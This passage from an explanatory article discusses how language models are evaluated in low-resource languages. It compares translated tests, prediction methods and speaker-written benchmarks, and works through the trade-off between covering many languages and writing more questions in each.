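Translated tests did better than prediction on XNLI and XQuAD, which were translated from English. On TyDiQA, where people wrote the questions in each language, translated tests were no better than guessing the mean, and prediction was clearly better. This is good evidence that a translated test can look accurate just because researchers compare it with another translated test.

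An error of almost five points is larger than most of the gains that papers report. The predictors describe the languages and the training data but not the model, so the method can't show whether a new model has improved. *ProxyLM* (2024) tries to fix this by adding the scores of other models that are faster to run. The hidden languages all had tests, so they resemble the languages that benchmarks already tend to include. Errors for a language with almost no text could be much larger.

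### Tests that speakers write

Human-made tests for low-resource languages mostly come from small regional projects such as MasakhaNER. IrokoBench covers 16 African languages with tests of knowledge, inference and mathematics. Uppadhyay and colleagues attribute almost all of the coverage of the Atlantic-Congo family (39 languages) to IrokoBench and two similar suites, AfroBench and Uhuru. They count IrokoBench among the tests created from scratch, but its three parts adapt existing benchmarks, so a test made for African languages may not have originated in one.

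*The Ongiini-Eval-OW Benchmark* (2026) proposes testing translation into Oshindonga and Oshikwanyama, two closely related languages of Namibia and Angola, with 180 unpublished items. Its designers expect that differences of less than about 3 chrF++ points will often be indistinguishable from chance. They plan to publish an uncertainty interval with every score and to leave results for particular kinds of sentence out of the rankings, because each kind has only about nine items. A test of this size can show whether a system works at all in Oshindonga, but it often can't tell two good systems apart.

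Few projects publish what human annotation costs. Only 17 of the 51 benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues audited disclose how they paid annotators, and eight report who the annotators were. Issaka and colleagues cite an estimate that tens of millions of dollars were spent between 2021 and 2024 on more than 2,000 benchmarks, mostly for English and a few other well-resourced languages. That suggests an average of around 10,000 dollars or more per benchmark, which is a poor guide to the price of adding a low-resource language, where finding and training annotators may cost more than the labelling. Academic rewards don't encourage wider coverage either, since Blasi and colleagues found that papers covering more languages did not collect more citations.

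### Many languages or better tests?

Suppose a team can afford 12,000 questions and wants to know how much a new model improves on an old one. Let the true gains vary between languages with a standard deviation of 3 points, and let exactly one of the two models be right on 20 percent of questions. For n languages with m questions each, the standard error of the average gain is

√( 3²/n + 2,000/(n × m) )

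where 2,000 is 0.20 × 100², the variance from a single question in squared points. The second term depends only on the total number of questions, so spreading them more thinly always makes the average more precise:

| Languages | Questions in each | Standard error in one language | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,200 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| 40 | 300 | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| 120 | 100 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

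A team that cares about the average should test many languages, while a team that wants to tell Hausa speakers which model to use should test fewer languages with more questions in each. Spreading the same number of questions over 120 languages instead of 40 barely improves the estimate of the average, and it almost doubles the error in each language. This calculation makes long lists look better than they are, because it leaves out the fixed cost of starting work in each language and treats all questions as equally valid.

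The main argument for short language lists is validity. Bad translations can hurt one model more than another, and a longer list doesn't average that error away. Uppadhyay and colleagues found that the benchmarks with the most culturally grounded content cover the fewest languages. The benchmarks with the widest coverage have other weaknesses. *GlotEval* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that runs 22 benchmarks in more than 1,500 languages and can select a group such as the Bantu languages. But beyond about 550 languages, its only test is Taxi-1500, which uses Bible verses.

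The argument for long lists of languages is that a language without any score is easy to ignore. A rough test can reveal a complete failure, such as XLM-R's in Wolof, that a careful test in Finnish would have missed. But Issaka and colleagues warn that a passable translation score might lead developers to declare performance in a language good enough and stop funding better tests.

The two approaches can be combined. A cheap test built from translated sentences in 200 languages can show where a model fails badly and which languages deserve a closer look. Speakers can then write a few hundred questions to check the result in some of those languages. Where the two tests disagree, the speakers' test is the better evidence. Collections such as FLORES-200 have translated sentences for only about 200 languages, so speakers would have to write the first test for the rest.
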